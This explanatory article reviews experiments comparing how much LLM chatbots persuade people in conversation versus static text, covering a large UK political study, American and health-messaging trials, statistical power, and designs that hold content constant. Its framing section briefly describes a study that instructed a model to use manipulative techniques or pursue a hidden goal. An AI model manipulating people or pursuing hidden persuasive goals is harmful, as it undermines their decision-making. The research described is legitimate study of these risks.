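# Why AI Persuades More in Conversation Than in Text

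## What is being compared: a conversation and a text

Large language models (LLMs) are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They are trained on text and write replies to what people type. Researchers have used controlled experiments to test whether arguments made by LLMs change people's minds. In much of the early work, people read a single short argument written by a model. Later experiments let people talk back to the model. In one very large British study, these conversations changed people's views more than the texts did, and researchers still disagree about why.

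Suppose two adults in Britain are equally lukewarm about a proposed housing policy. One spends about a minute reading a 200-word argument for it written by OpenAI's model GPT-4o. The other discusses it for nine minutes with GPT-4o, which has been instructed to persuade them. The conversation lasts seven turns, each made up of one message from the person and one reply. Both people then give their opinion of the policy again. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison as part of a study of 76,977 UK adults, in which the conversations averaged nine minutes and seven turns.

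### Persuasion, manipulation and informing

Druckman (2021), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, adopts a standard definition from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe. Persuasion is "a successful intentional effort at influencing another's mental state through communication", where the other person keeps some freedom to refuse, which rules out threats. The definition also requires intent, and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by LLMs, notes that concepts such as belief and intent are hard to apply to AI systems. This is mostly not a problem in the experiments, because the researchers themselves write the instruction to persuade.

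Authors disagree about whether manipulation is a kind of persuasion. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Simon prefers a narrower usage that excludes manipulation, in which persuasion means giving people reasons they can inspect and reject.

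The wider sense suits the experiments better because a rating scale records that someone's view changed, but not whether a sound or misleading argument changed it. El-Sayed and colleagues also concede that honest and manipulative persuasion are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite proven health benefits and shame the client's body in the same session. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind faced the same problem in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They told a model to use manipulative techniques in one condition, and in another gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. They still called their outcome "persuasive efficacy", since a change of mind after either conversation might come from honest or manipulative elements.

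Informing and persuading differ in the speaker's goal. Druckman lists objective informing and advocacy as separate goals, and a speaker can pursue either with the same sentence. An LLM informs when it answers a question about the cost of a housing scheme, but it persuades when it has instructions to raise support for the scheme and mentions the same cost because it is low. A reader can also learn a lot from an argument without changing their view.

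### Attitudes, beliefs and behaviour

An attitude is a person's evaluation of something: a policy, a candidate, a product. A belief is something the person takes to be true. Druckman connects the two with a simple model:

Attitude = Σ vᵢwᵢ

Here vᵢ is how well or badly the person thinks the thing does on attribute i, and wᵢ is how much weight the person gives that attribute, with the weights adding up to 1. Druckman's example is a housing development that would help the economy and harm the environment. To use invented numbers on a scale from −100 to 100, someone might score the development at 40 for the economy and −60 for the environment and give each a weight of 0.5, so the attitude is 20 − 30 = −10. A persuader could raise it to +10 by convincing this person that the environmental harm is smaller, −20 instead of −60, or by getting them to weight the economy at 0.7 and the environment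 at 0.3 without changing any belief. Because both changes produce the same attitude rating, a researcher can't tell them apart from that rating alone.

Most of the experiments measure attitude, usually as how far people agree with a policy statement, though Akbulut and colleagues call their own 0 to 100 rating a belief. A change in attitude need not lead to a change in behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on people's support for a petition was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing (a correlation of 0.05). The researchers warn that earlier findings on attitudes, including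 comparisons of conversations with static messages, may therefore carry over poorly to behaviour.

### How the experiments run

In the UK study, 76,977 participants first rated their agreement with three statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100. They were then randomly assigned to different conditions. Some read a static message, a fixed text that the reader cannot answer. Others received conversational delivery, in which the model argued for a position over several turns and the person replied between them. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone rated the same statements again.

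The persuasive effect is the treatment group's average second rating minus the control group's, in percentage points (pp) of the 0 to 100 scale. If the conversation group's average goes from 50 to 62 and the control group's from 50 to 52, the effect is 10 pp, not 12, because two points of the rise happened without any persuasion. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so the comparison would work without the first rating. Researchers collect it anyway because adjusting for it makes the estimate more precise.

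This protection weakens if people drop out of one group more than another. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after random assignment, depending on the experiment, and found some signs that dropout differed between conditions. The main results held when they repeated the analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion.

Control groups also differ between studies, so an "effect" does not always mean the same thing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had their control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic, which removes any effect of merely chatting with an AI. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, showed their control group an unrelated video. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs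 one-sided information cards on the same topic that the other participants discussed with the model. Their figures therefore measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, and would presumably be larger against a group that had read nothing.

The studies also use "percentage point" to mean different things. Chen and colleagues report that their chatbot raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points, meaning that 13 more people in every hundred supported it. The petition figures above also count people. In the UK study, a percentage point is one point on the rating scale, so an effect of 10 percentage points could come from everyone moving ten points or from one person in five moving fifty.

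### Measured change and perceived persuasiveness

A simpler method is to ask readers how persuasive they find a text. This measures perceived persuasiveness, which is the reader's opinion of the text and not a change in their view of the issue. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such opinions when it classed its o1 model as a medium risk for political persuasion. They cite earlier research in which perceived effectiveness rarely tracked actual effectiveness.

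A text can get higher persuasiveness ratings than another and still change attitudes less, even though the people who find a text convincing are often the people it convinces. Suppose readers give text A an average of 70 out of 100 for persuasiveness and text B an average of 60, but A shifts its readers' attitudes by 4 percentage points and B by 6. Within each text, the readers who gave the highest ratings may well have moved the most. But an evaluator who compares the two texts by their average ratings will choose A, which changes attitudes less.

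People's judgements of a conversation have a similar weakness. In a fundraising experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, participants rated an AI above professional canvassers on all 14 questions about how their conversation partner had influenced them. The researchers caution that the uniformly high ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. If so, asking people why a conversation swayed them will not establish the reason either.

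### The advantage as a difference and as a ratio

The conversational advantage, in percentage points, is C − T, where C is the persuasive effect of a conversation and T is that of a static message for the same position. It can also be expressed as a ratio, C/T, or as a percentage gain, (C − T)/T.

For GPT-4o, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report an advantage of 2.94 pp and describe the conversation as 41% more persuasive than the text. These two numbers fix the other two:

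T = 2.94 / 0.41 ≈ 7.2 pp

C = 7.2 + 2.94 ≈ 10.1 pp

The same calculation for GPT-4.5, where conversation had an advantage of 3.60 pp or 52%, gives about 6.9 pp for the text and 10.5 pp for the conversation. The conversation figure matches the 10.51 pp that the researchers report separately. However, the accepted manuscript by Hackenburg and colleagues puts the effect of GPT-4o's text at 6.1 pp, and 2.94 is 48% of 6.1, not 41%. The value of 7.2 pp follows from 2.94 pp and 41%, which appear in both versions of the paper.

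The difference is the more reliable of the two measures. C and T are both distances from the control group's average, so subtracting T from C cancels that average out. The researchers left the control group out and compared the conversation and text groups directly. For GPT-4.5, they used only conversations with the version of the model that had written the texts, and excluded those in which a second model had picked the most persuasive of several candidate replies. The ratio still depends on the control group: if its average happens to be too low, C and T both grow by the same amount and the ratio shrinks towards 1. Percentages can also make a small gain look large. A gain of 3 pp is 150% over a text that moved people by 2 pp, but 15% over one that moved them by 20 pp.

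### What changes between the text and the conversation

The two people in the opening example dealt with the same model and the same policy, but almost everything else about their experience differed. Researchers have based competing explanations on at least four of these differences.

One difference is length. An LLM can produce a lot of text quickly. In the experiments of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the AI averaged 294 words per reply, and in one of them conversations lasted about six and a half turns. That comes to roughly 1,900 words, more than nine times the length of a 200-word message, with room for many more facts. But conversations can be much shorter. The chatbot in Chen and colleagues' first experiment wrote a median of 258 words in total.

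A conversation and a text can also differ in how well they fit the person. A model can tailor even a static message to someone's age, politics or stated opinion if it has that information beforehand. Only a conversation allows contingency, where each reply depends on what the other party has just said. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) own account of the UK study, describes AI discussions that "feel tailored and engaging", but a reply can feel tailored even if everyone would have received much the same one.

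A conversation also requires the person to write, whereas a reader can skim. Participants in Chen and colleagues' first experiment typed about 100 words each. Putting a view into words may make people think harder about the arguments (elaboration), which could strengthen the persuasive effect. It could equally prompt them to come up with objections (counterarguing) and so weaken the effect. People in a conversation also partly choose how much of the AI's argument they receive. Participants in the UK study could stop after two turns and keep their fee, but their conversations averaged seven turns.

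Finally, a conversation can change who seems to be speaking. A text on a screen may read like a leaflet, but a partner that answers at once can create social presence, the sense of being in contact with another social being. It can also encourage anthropomorphism, where people credit a machine with a mind or feelings. Both are distinct from the source label, which is what people are told about whether a human or an AI wrote the words.

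A single reply can involve all four. Suppose the second person objects that the housing policy would fill the village with traffic, and the model replies with three figures on road use around new estates. The reply adds information that the 200-word text lacked, and it addresses this person's worry. The person had to state an objection to get it, and it may read like the answer of someone who was listening. Comparing the two groups' ratings measures only the combined effect, so researchers who want to know which part matters have to hold some parts constant while they vary another.

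## How much more a conversation persuades

The clearest evidence that conversation persuades more than text comes from the British study. In two separate experiments, conversations of up to ten turns moved attitudes further than 200-word texts, by 2.94 pp with GPT-4o and 3.60 pp with GPT-4.5. If the two formats were equally persuasive, a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments (p < .001). Hackenburg and colleagues made the comparison only to check an assumption before their main questions about model size, training and prompts.

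Most other researchers who have compared the formats found no clear difference. Some of their experiments were too small to detect a gap of 3 percentage points, and some compared a chatbot with a text by a different author.

### Two American experiments

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on politics in school teaching with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each treated participant's initial position in one of four ways. Some people read a generic message, written without any information about them. Others read a microtargeted message, which drew on their answers about matters such as age, religion, income and party. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case directly. The fourth had a six-turn motivational interview, a counselling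 style in which the interviewer asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change.

The researchers predicted that persuasion would rise in that order, from the generic message to the motivational interview, but it did not. Most of the treatments moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with control groups that had read or chatted about board games. The direct conversation did about as well as the two messages. The motivational interview was often the weakest treatment, and it had no significant effect on immigration attitudes. The microtargeted message, which did about as well as the generic one, is the fairest text to compare with the conversations, because the model also had the person's background information in both kinds of conversation.

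Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences above about 1.5 percentage points. If conversation always added 3 points, as it did in Britain, they should have detected it. But the advantage may be proportional to the effect of the text. In that case, conversation would add 41% to 52% to a text effect of 2.5 to 4 points. That is only 1 to 2 points, close to the smallest difference they could reliably detect, so the American and British results would conflict much less.

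### How many people a comparison needs

A finding of "no significant difference" means little unless the experiment included enough people to detect the difference in question. A short calculation gives the number needed.

Suppose each format has n people, and their ratings have a standard deviation of SD, which measures how widely individuals vary around the average. The gap between the two group averages then has a standard error, or typical chance error, of SD × √(2/n). Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference that is not there, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is. To meet both conditions, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the 5% and 0.84 for the 80%). Solving for n gives:

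People per group = 2 × 2.8² × SD² / difference² ≈ 15.7 × SD² / difference²

With an assumed SD of 20 points on the 0 to 100 scale:

To detect 3 pp: 15.7 × 400 / 9 ≈ 700 people per group

To detect 1 pp: 15.7 × 400 / 1 ≈ 6,300 people per group

Detecting a difference one third as large takes nine times as many people. The SD matters just as much, because halving it cuts the required number to a quarter. Researchers therefore adjust for people's first ratings, which removes much of the variation between individuals. The SD in the formula is the variation that remains.

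Argyle and colleagues had a little over 300 people in each group of each experiment. With an SD of 20, groups of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 4.5 pp or more. Detecting 1.5 pp would require an SD under 7. The SD may have been that low, because they measured the change in an average of three answers, which varies less than a single rating. But with an SD of 10, the smallest difference they could reliably detect would be about 2.25 pp. At that SD, each experiment would have missed a 1 pp advantage about three times in four, and a 2 pp advantage about three times in ten.

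### Paragraphs and Telegram chats in Hebrew

*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) describes a much smaller comparison, run entirely in Hebrew. In it, 200 people answered five yes-or-no questions about Israeli policy, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. One group of 50 then discussed the questions with a GPT-4 bot on the messaging app Telegram, stopping when they felt they had covered everything. Another 50 read a paragraph by GPT-4 on each question. The remaining 100 either talked to a human partner or read paragraphs written by a human. Everyone then answered the five questions again.

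People changed 19.2% of their answers after talking to the bot and 18.4% after reading its paragraphs. With 50 people and five questions per group, that is 48 of 250 answers compared with 46. Even if all 250 answers were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 7 percentage points. Havin and Kleinman also ran a Bayesian test, which they interpret as strong support for no difference, but such a test can favour zero over a wide range of possible differences without ruling out a small one.

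The measure has its own problems. The researchers had no untreated group, so nobody knows how many answers people would have changed just from being asked twice. They also counted every change of answer, whatever its direction. The bot's opinions were random, so it sometimes agreed with the person from the start. If that person then switched, they had moved away from the bot's position, but the researchers still counted the change. The study shows that people reconsider after both formats, but it is weak evidence of which one persuades more.

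### What the meta-analysis compared

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, which can make up for small samples. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. Seven of the comparisons used single messages and five used interactive conversations. There was no significant difference between the formats (p = .525).

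Each of the 12 comparisons in the meta-analysis measured an AI against a human in the same format, so the result doesn't show whether conversation persuades more than text. Suppose that a text moves people by 6 pp and a conversation moves them by 9 pp, whether the persuader is an AI or a human. The gap between AI and human would be zero in both formats, so the meta-analysis would show no difference between them, even though conversation persuaded 50% more than text.

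Hölbling and colleagues also ran an analysis that accounted for the model and the topic, and found that AI did worse relative to humans in single messages than in conversations, by 0.494 standard deviations (p < .001). But the analysis estimated six numbers from 12 data points, and the researchers warn that it may fit chance patterns in the data. Format and model were also hard to separate, because all five interactive comparisons used GPT-4 or Claude, while five of the seven single-message comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Neither analysis measures how much more AI persuades in conversation than in text.

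### Chatbots against leaflets

*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot persuades parents better than the written materials health agencies already provide. The study included 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada. Their children had not been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical and other cancers, or the parents were unsure whether they had. Some parents read government health materials of 589 to 680 words. Others chatted for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which had been given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. One version of the chatbot wrote in the model's usual style, and another kept every reply to three sentences or fewer.

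Parents rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to vaccinate the child within a year. Compared with no message, the government materials raised this rating by 13.5 points, the usual-style chatbot by 12.1 and the short-reply chatbot by 8.4. The 1.35-point difference between the materials and the usual-style chatbot could easily be chance (p = .564). The short-reply chatbot did significantly worse than the materials, by 5.05 points (p = .023).

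About 19% of the parents assigned to a chatbot never gave the second rating, compared with 13% of those assigned to the materials. The researchers estimated the missing ratings statistically. Parents who dropped out had started out slightly more hesitant about vaccines, so the chatbots' true effect may be even smaller if the estimates did not fully correct for this.

A larger trial, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, had somewhat more favourable results for conversation. In October 2025 its researchers recruited 7,368 Americans who had unvaccinated children or no children yet. They compared a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, a brochure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and a control conversation on an unrelated topic. The persuasive conversation raised intentions to vaccinate sons by 9.73 points and daughters by 7.72, while the brochure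 raised them by 8.04 and 5.51. Conversation was ahead by 1.69 points for sons and 2.21 for daughters, but neither difference was significant (p = .268 and p = .120). The p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly −1.3 to 4.7 points for sons and −0.6 to 5.0 for daughters, so the results are consistent with a 3-point advantage or with none.

The conversation also produced more very large changes, of over 30 points, than the brochure did. A conversation might persuade a few people strongly and have little effect on the rest, which a comparison of averages would partly hide. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so a new trial is needed to confirm the result.

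Two other chatbot trials appear more successful but are weaker evidence about format. Sehgal and colleagues mention an earlier American trial in which a GPT-4 chatbot beat a CDC brochure, but parents spent substantially longer with the chatbot. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* reports a Chinese trial in which 49.1% of parents with access to a chatbot consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of parents without it. The comparison group received usual care rather than a leaflet, so the trial cannot show whether a conversation persuades more than written text.

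A chatbot differs from a leaflet in author as well as format, so it could do better because the AI writes more persuasively, even if being able to reply makes no difference. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of author and format in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*. They recruited 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for bowel cancer. One group read an unrelated short story, one read a patient leaflet by medical experts, one read a single message by GPT-4.1, and one had a conversation with GPT-4.1. The message was about 640 words long, according to BiotechHunter's listing of the trial, *Effect of Static vs. Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*. In the conversations, the model wrote 1,226 words on average.

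Compared with the short story, the expert leaflet raised people's intention to take a stool test by 7.5 points, the AI's written message by 12.9 and the conversation by 13.8. The conversation beat the leaflet by 6.3 points, but the written message also beat it by 5.4. If the researchers had tested only the chatbot and the leaflet, they might have credited the 6.3-point lead to conversation.

That leaves 0.9 points between the AI's two formats, with a 90% confidence interval from −3.05 to 4.82. For colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, the message was ahead by about 1.3 points (interval for conversation minus message: −4.52 to 1.89). Neither difference was significant, but the researchers could not establish that the formats were equivalent either. The sample was too small for a firm answer. The standard deviation for the stool test was 21.5, so detecting a 3-point difference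 would have taken about 800 people per group. With about 220 in each, the study could reliably detect only differences of nearly 6 points or more.

### Why the results differ

The comparisons differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| Study | Text | Conversation | Conversation minus text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | 200 words by the same model | 2 to 10 turns | +2.94 pp |
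| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4.5 | 200 words by the same model | 2 to 10 turns | +3.60 pp |
| Argyle and colleagues | One message by GPT-4 | 6 turns, a few minutes at most | No detectable difference |
| Havin and Kleinman | Five paragraphs by GPT-4 | Open-ended, on Telegram | +0.8 percentage points in answers changed |
| Sehgal and colleagues, bowel cancer | About 640 words by GPT-4.1 | About 1,226 words from the AI, 6.5 minutes | +0.9 (stool test), −1.3 (colonoscopy) |
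| Sehgal and colleagues, HPV | 589 to 680 words of government material | About 821 words from the AI (usual style) or 373 (short replies) | −1.35 (usual style), −5.05 (short replies) |
| *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* | CDC brochure | Brief chat with GPT-4 Turbo | +1.69 (sons), +2.21 (daughters) |

The length of the conversations is the most obvious possible explanation, but it cannot be the only one. Conversations in the study by Argyle and colleagues had almost as many turns as the British average of seven but lasted a few minutes at most, and the researchers caution that longer ones might have worked better. However, people in the bowel cancer trial spent six and a half minutes with the chatbot, not far below the British average of nine, and it was not clearly more persuasive than the written message.

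The comparison text probably matters at least as much. A 200-word message leaves out many arguments that fit in a conversation, while a 640-word message or a government leaflet leaves out fewer. The short-reply chatbot in the HPV trial wrote only about 60% as many words as the government materials, and it was the only conversation that did significantly worse than a text. This difference in content is a reason to doubt that the exchange itself produced the British advantage. The quality of the text matters too, because a chatbot has to be very persuasive just to match a leaflet that raises intentions by 13.5 points.

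Models also vary widely in how well they persuade in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size but were released about seven months apart and trained differently after the initial stage. The newer one was more persuasive by 3.50 pp, which is about as large as the advantage of conversation over text. Conversations with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, moved people by about 6 pp. In a different experiment, a written message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 pp. A conversation with a weak model may therefore be no more persuasive than a written message from a strong one. Still, a weak model is unlikely to explain the health results. The usual-style HPV chatbot did no better than the leaflet, even though it ran on GPT-4o, which is from the same family as one of the British models.

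A model's instructions can also widen or close the gap. Each British conversation used one of eight persuasion strategies, chosen at random, so the average includes some that worked badly. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.60 pp, compared with 8.34 pp for telling it simply to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging, did significantly worse than that simple instruction. The motivational interviews of Argyle and colleagues, which were similar and in which the model was told not to introduce new arguments, also did poorly.

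The bowel cancer chatbot also had instructions to use motivational interviewing, although it spent most of its turns giving concrete detail and teaching facts. Its failure to beat the written message is therefore evidence about only one way of running a conversation. The trial did not include a chatbot told to argue hard for screening, which might have done better.

The subject may matter too. The British and American experiments asked for opinions on public policy, whereas the health trials asked people what they intended to do about their own health or their children's. A good argument can change a policy opinion immediately, but someone considering a colonoscopy also has to think about the discomfort and the time off work, which a chatbot can't remove. This might help explain why the AI conversation beat the expert leaflet on stool tests but not on colonoscopy. It doesn't explain why the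 message the AI wrote did just as well as the conversation.

### How far the advantage is established

British adults who discussed a political issue with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 changed their views about 3 percentage points more than those who read 200 words by the same model. In *Language models are persuasive*, a commentary on this study and a related one on elections, Stafford writes that dialogue is more persuasive than broadcast, but also that the models "didn't unambiguously outperform a static message". That doubt is hard to justify for the British comparison, because the advantage appeared with two models in two separate experiments. However, one team obtained both results with the same kind of survey, so an independent replication would still be valuable.

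Judging by the other experiments, the advantage of conversation is unlikely to be 3 percentage points for every topic, model and text. An advantage of that size is inside the confidence intervals for the stool test and both results in the large HPV trial, and only just inside the interval for the usual-style HPV chatbot (−5.9 to about 3.2). But it is outside the interval for colonoscopy, and Argyle and colleagues would probably have detected it if their estimate of their own precision is right. An advantage of 1 or 2 points is compatible with nearly all of these results, but so is no advantage at all.

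The evidence that conversation persuades more than a longer text is weak. Neither the 640-word AI message nor the government materials were significantly less persuasive than a chatbot, and the short-reply chatbot shows that a conversation can be less persuasive than text. None of these health trials was large enough to detect a 1-percentage-point advantage over a longer text, which would take about 6,300 people per group with a standard deviation of 20 points.

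## Holding the content constant

In the British study, conversation was 41% more persuasive than text with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5, but the conversations also had room for more arguments than the 200-word texts. To tell whether the exchange or the extra material made the difference, researchers have to give both groups the same content, and "the same content" can mean several things.

### What counts as the same content

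A text and a conversation about the housing policy can have the same position (both argue for it), the same arguments (both claim, say, that it would lower rents), and the same facts (both support that claim with the same figures). They can also have the same number of words. In the strictest case, they consist of exactly the same sentences, and the only difference is whether the person reads them as a finished text or receives them in reply to messages.

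Matching two texts for length doesn't ensure that they contain the same facts, or vice versa. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an LLM chatbot and a text-based game presented the same five facts about recycling or public transport, but the chatbot used 534 words on average and the game used 1,892.

The British texts and conversations had only their position and model in common. Hackenburg and colleagues did not require the model to repeat the text's arguments or facts in conversation. Havin and Kleinman also did not match their paragraphs to what the bot said on Telegram, but they used a different set of paragraphs for each reader, so one unusually good or bad text could not determine the result.

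### Splitting the advantage in two

Suppose a third group reads the words of the conversations as text, without taking part. If R is the persuasive effect of reading them, the conversational advantage splits into two parts:

C − T = (C − R) + (R − T)

C is still the effect of the live conversation, and T is still the effect of the original short text. C − R is the effect of conversing, because it compares people who received the same words in different ways. R − T compares two texts, so it is the effect of their different content. The two differences add up to the total, C − T, because R cancels out.

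For GPT-4o, C was about 10.1 pp and T about 7.2 pp, a difference of 2.9. Nobody measured R, so the values in this table are invented:

| If R were | Effect of conversing (C − R) | Effect of different content (R − T) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 pp | 2.9 pp | 0 |
| 9.1 pp | 1.0 pp | 1.9 pp |
| 10.1 pp | 0 | 2.9 pp |
| 11.1 pp | −1.0 pp | 3.9 pp |

The British result fits all four rows. In the last one, the conversation's words would persuade better as a text than they did live, which could happen if replying distracts people or makes them think of objections. If R is 10.1, a campaign could get the whole benefit of a chatbot by publishing a longer leaflet, but if R is 7.2, the extra words don't persuade someone who only reads them any further.

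The effect of different content may still come partly from the conversation. In the housing example, the model's figures on road use count as content, but the model might never have mentioned them if the person had not brought up traffic. The formula measures how much taking part matters for a given set of words, so it leaves open whether the model could have written equally persuasive words without anyone to talk to.

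### Four conditions instead of two

A longer text allows a finer split. Researchers would then have four conditions, each of which adds something to the one above it:

| Condition | What the person gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Short generic text | About 200 words, the same for everyone | (starting point) |
| Long matched text | An essay with the same claims as a conversation | More facts, more words and more reading time |
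| Yoked transcript | A record of someone else's conversation | The form of a dialogue, and another person's questions and objections |
| Live conversation | Replies to the person's own messages | Fit to this person, the need to write, and a partner who answers |

With L as the effect of the long text, the advantage becomes:

C − T = (L − T) + (R − L) + (C − R)

L − T measures the value of the extra information. To match the long text to a conversation, researchers can identify the fact-checkable claims in the conversation and have the model write an essay that contains them. Matching only the number of claims is easier but less reliable, since the essay's claims might be weaker.

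In the transcript condition, each participant reads the record of another participant's conversation. The design is called "yoked" because it ties each reader to one talker. If some conversations run to 3,000 words and others stop after 400, the readers get the same mix of lengths. Giving every reader an essay of average length would remove that variation.

R − L shows whether the form of a dialogue is persuasive in itself, and research on teaching suggests that it could be. In *Why students learn more from dialogue*, Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian had pairs of students watch a video of either a lecture or a tutor working with a student. The pairs who watched the tutoring learned more, and they could learn as much as the students being tutored. So if a transcript of a persuasive conversation beat an essay with the same facts, its form might be the reason.

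C − R includes everything that only a participant experiences. A large gap would show that taking part matters, but not whether the cause was the writing, the partner or the fit of the replies.

### Why someone else's transcript is an imperfect match

Suppose one person worries about traffic and another thinks the new homes will be too expensive for local people. The second person reads the first person's transcript and gets detailed figures on road use, but little about prices. They may even start worrying about traffic, which had not occurred to them. This reader could not take part in the conversation and also received arguments meant for someone else, so C − R would combine the effects of both. Pairing people who gave similar first ratings and raised the same main objection would reduce the mismatch, though not remove it.

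How serious the mismatch is depends on how much a model varies its replies. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 150 Americans discuss personal dilemmas with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, one model's replies to different people scored between 0.88 and 0.90. The people's own messages scored 0.49 to 0.56, so people who said quite different things got much the same answers. Some of this similarity comes from discussing the same dilemma, and all the conversations opened with the same scripted question. The models also had instructions not to argue for anything, and a model that has to rebut objections might vary its replies more.

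However, the replies were not interchangeable. After the conversation, each person wrote advice for someone facing the dilemma. Rahman and colleagues compared this advice with the person's own conversation and with another person's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. The advice shared more words and meaning with the person's own conversation. This yoking was only a way of analysing text, because no participant read another person's conversation.

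The live participant's messages cause a further problem. If researchers delete them, many of the AI's replies stop making sense, since a reader can't follow "that's a fair concern" without knowing the concern. If researchers keep them, the reader is exposed to another person's reactions, an influence the live participant didn't have. That person may concede the argument, which makes it look stronger, or hold out and raise new objections.

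People also follow a conversation less well from outside. In *Remembering conversation in group settings*, 60 participants recalled conversations after a short delay. Those who had only overheard them remembered significantly less than those who had spoken or been spoken to, and were less accurate about who had said what. This poorer memory is arguably part of the effect of conversing, so researchers need not remove it, but they would be wrong to attribute it to badly fitting replies. Unlike an overhearer, someone with a written transcript can also reread it.

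Researchers who study tutoring faced these problems long before LLMs. *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) describes experiments in which one team recorded each student's session with a computer tutor and showed the video to one other student. In one report on this yoked design, the tutored students learned more than the observers, but in another, both groups learned equally well.

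In seven experiments on physics, VanLehn and colleagues compared tutoring with studying texts that covered the same content. Dialogue was clearly better when beginners studied material written for more advanced students. When the material suited the students' level, dialogue had no reliable advantage. A tutor can notice that a student doesn't know a word and explain it, but that is little help to someone who already understands the text. If persuasion works similarly, conversation should have the largest advantage over text on technical subjects, where readers get lost, and the smallest on policies that anyone can follow in 200 words. But learning physics does not require anyone to give up an opinion, so these experiments are limited evidence about persuasion.

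### Experiments that match the information

Brand and Stafford (2022) ran one of the better-controlled tests of persuasion, though it did not use an LLM. For *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines*, they prepared 20 dialogues, each with 200 to 500 words of common questions and answers about the vaccines. They recruited 716 British adults who had said they were against the vaccines or neutral. About half chose which four dialogues to read, and the rest got four at random. Both groups received the same amount of information and spent a similar time on it.

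The people who chose were not persuaded more. The share who said they would refuse a vaccine fell from 54% to 47% among those who chose and from 53% to 42% among those who did not. Those who chose had 0.81 times the odds of becoming more willing to get vaccinated, with an 89% interval from 0.57 to 1.16, so choosing is unlikely to have raised the odds by much more than 16%.

Brand and Stafford designed the experiment to explain an earlier French one, in which a chatbot with prewritten answers had beaten 90 words of government information. Refusal fell from 36% to 29% among the chatbot's users. But the chatbot also gave people much more to read and explained why they should trust the researchers, which the government text did not. Brand and Stafford gave everybody the longer material and the explanation, and got a similar fall in refusal without a chat window. They conclude that the French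 chatbot may have done better simply because it delivered more information.

Altay, Schwartz and colleagues (2022) found a similar result for attitudes to genetically modified food in *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot*. They let some people pick arguments in a chatbot and showed others the full list of arguments and counterarguments. Both groups became much more favourable to the food, and they found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive. People did use the chatbot to pursue their own worries. For three of the four arguments, the best predictor of whether people selected the argument was how negative their view on that point had been. However, people with the list could see every argument and counterargument, and on average they spent longer on it. The chatbot may have achieved the same result with less reading, in which case picking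 relevant arguments did have some value.

Both experiments tested whether it helps people to choose from prepared answers, which is only one way of making information fit a person. Neither tested full conversation, because people could not type and nobody composed a reply for them. All of the vaccine dialogues also addressed common concerns, so even a random selection would often have been relevant.

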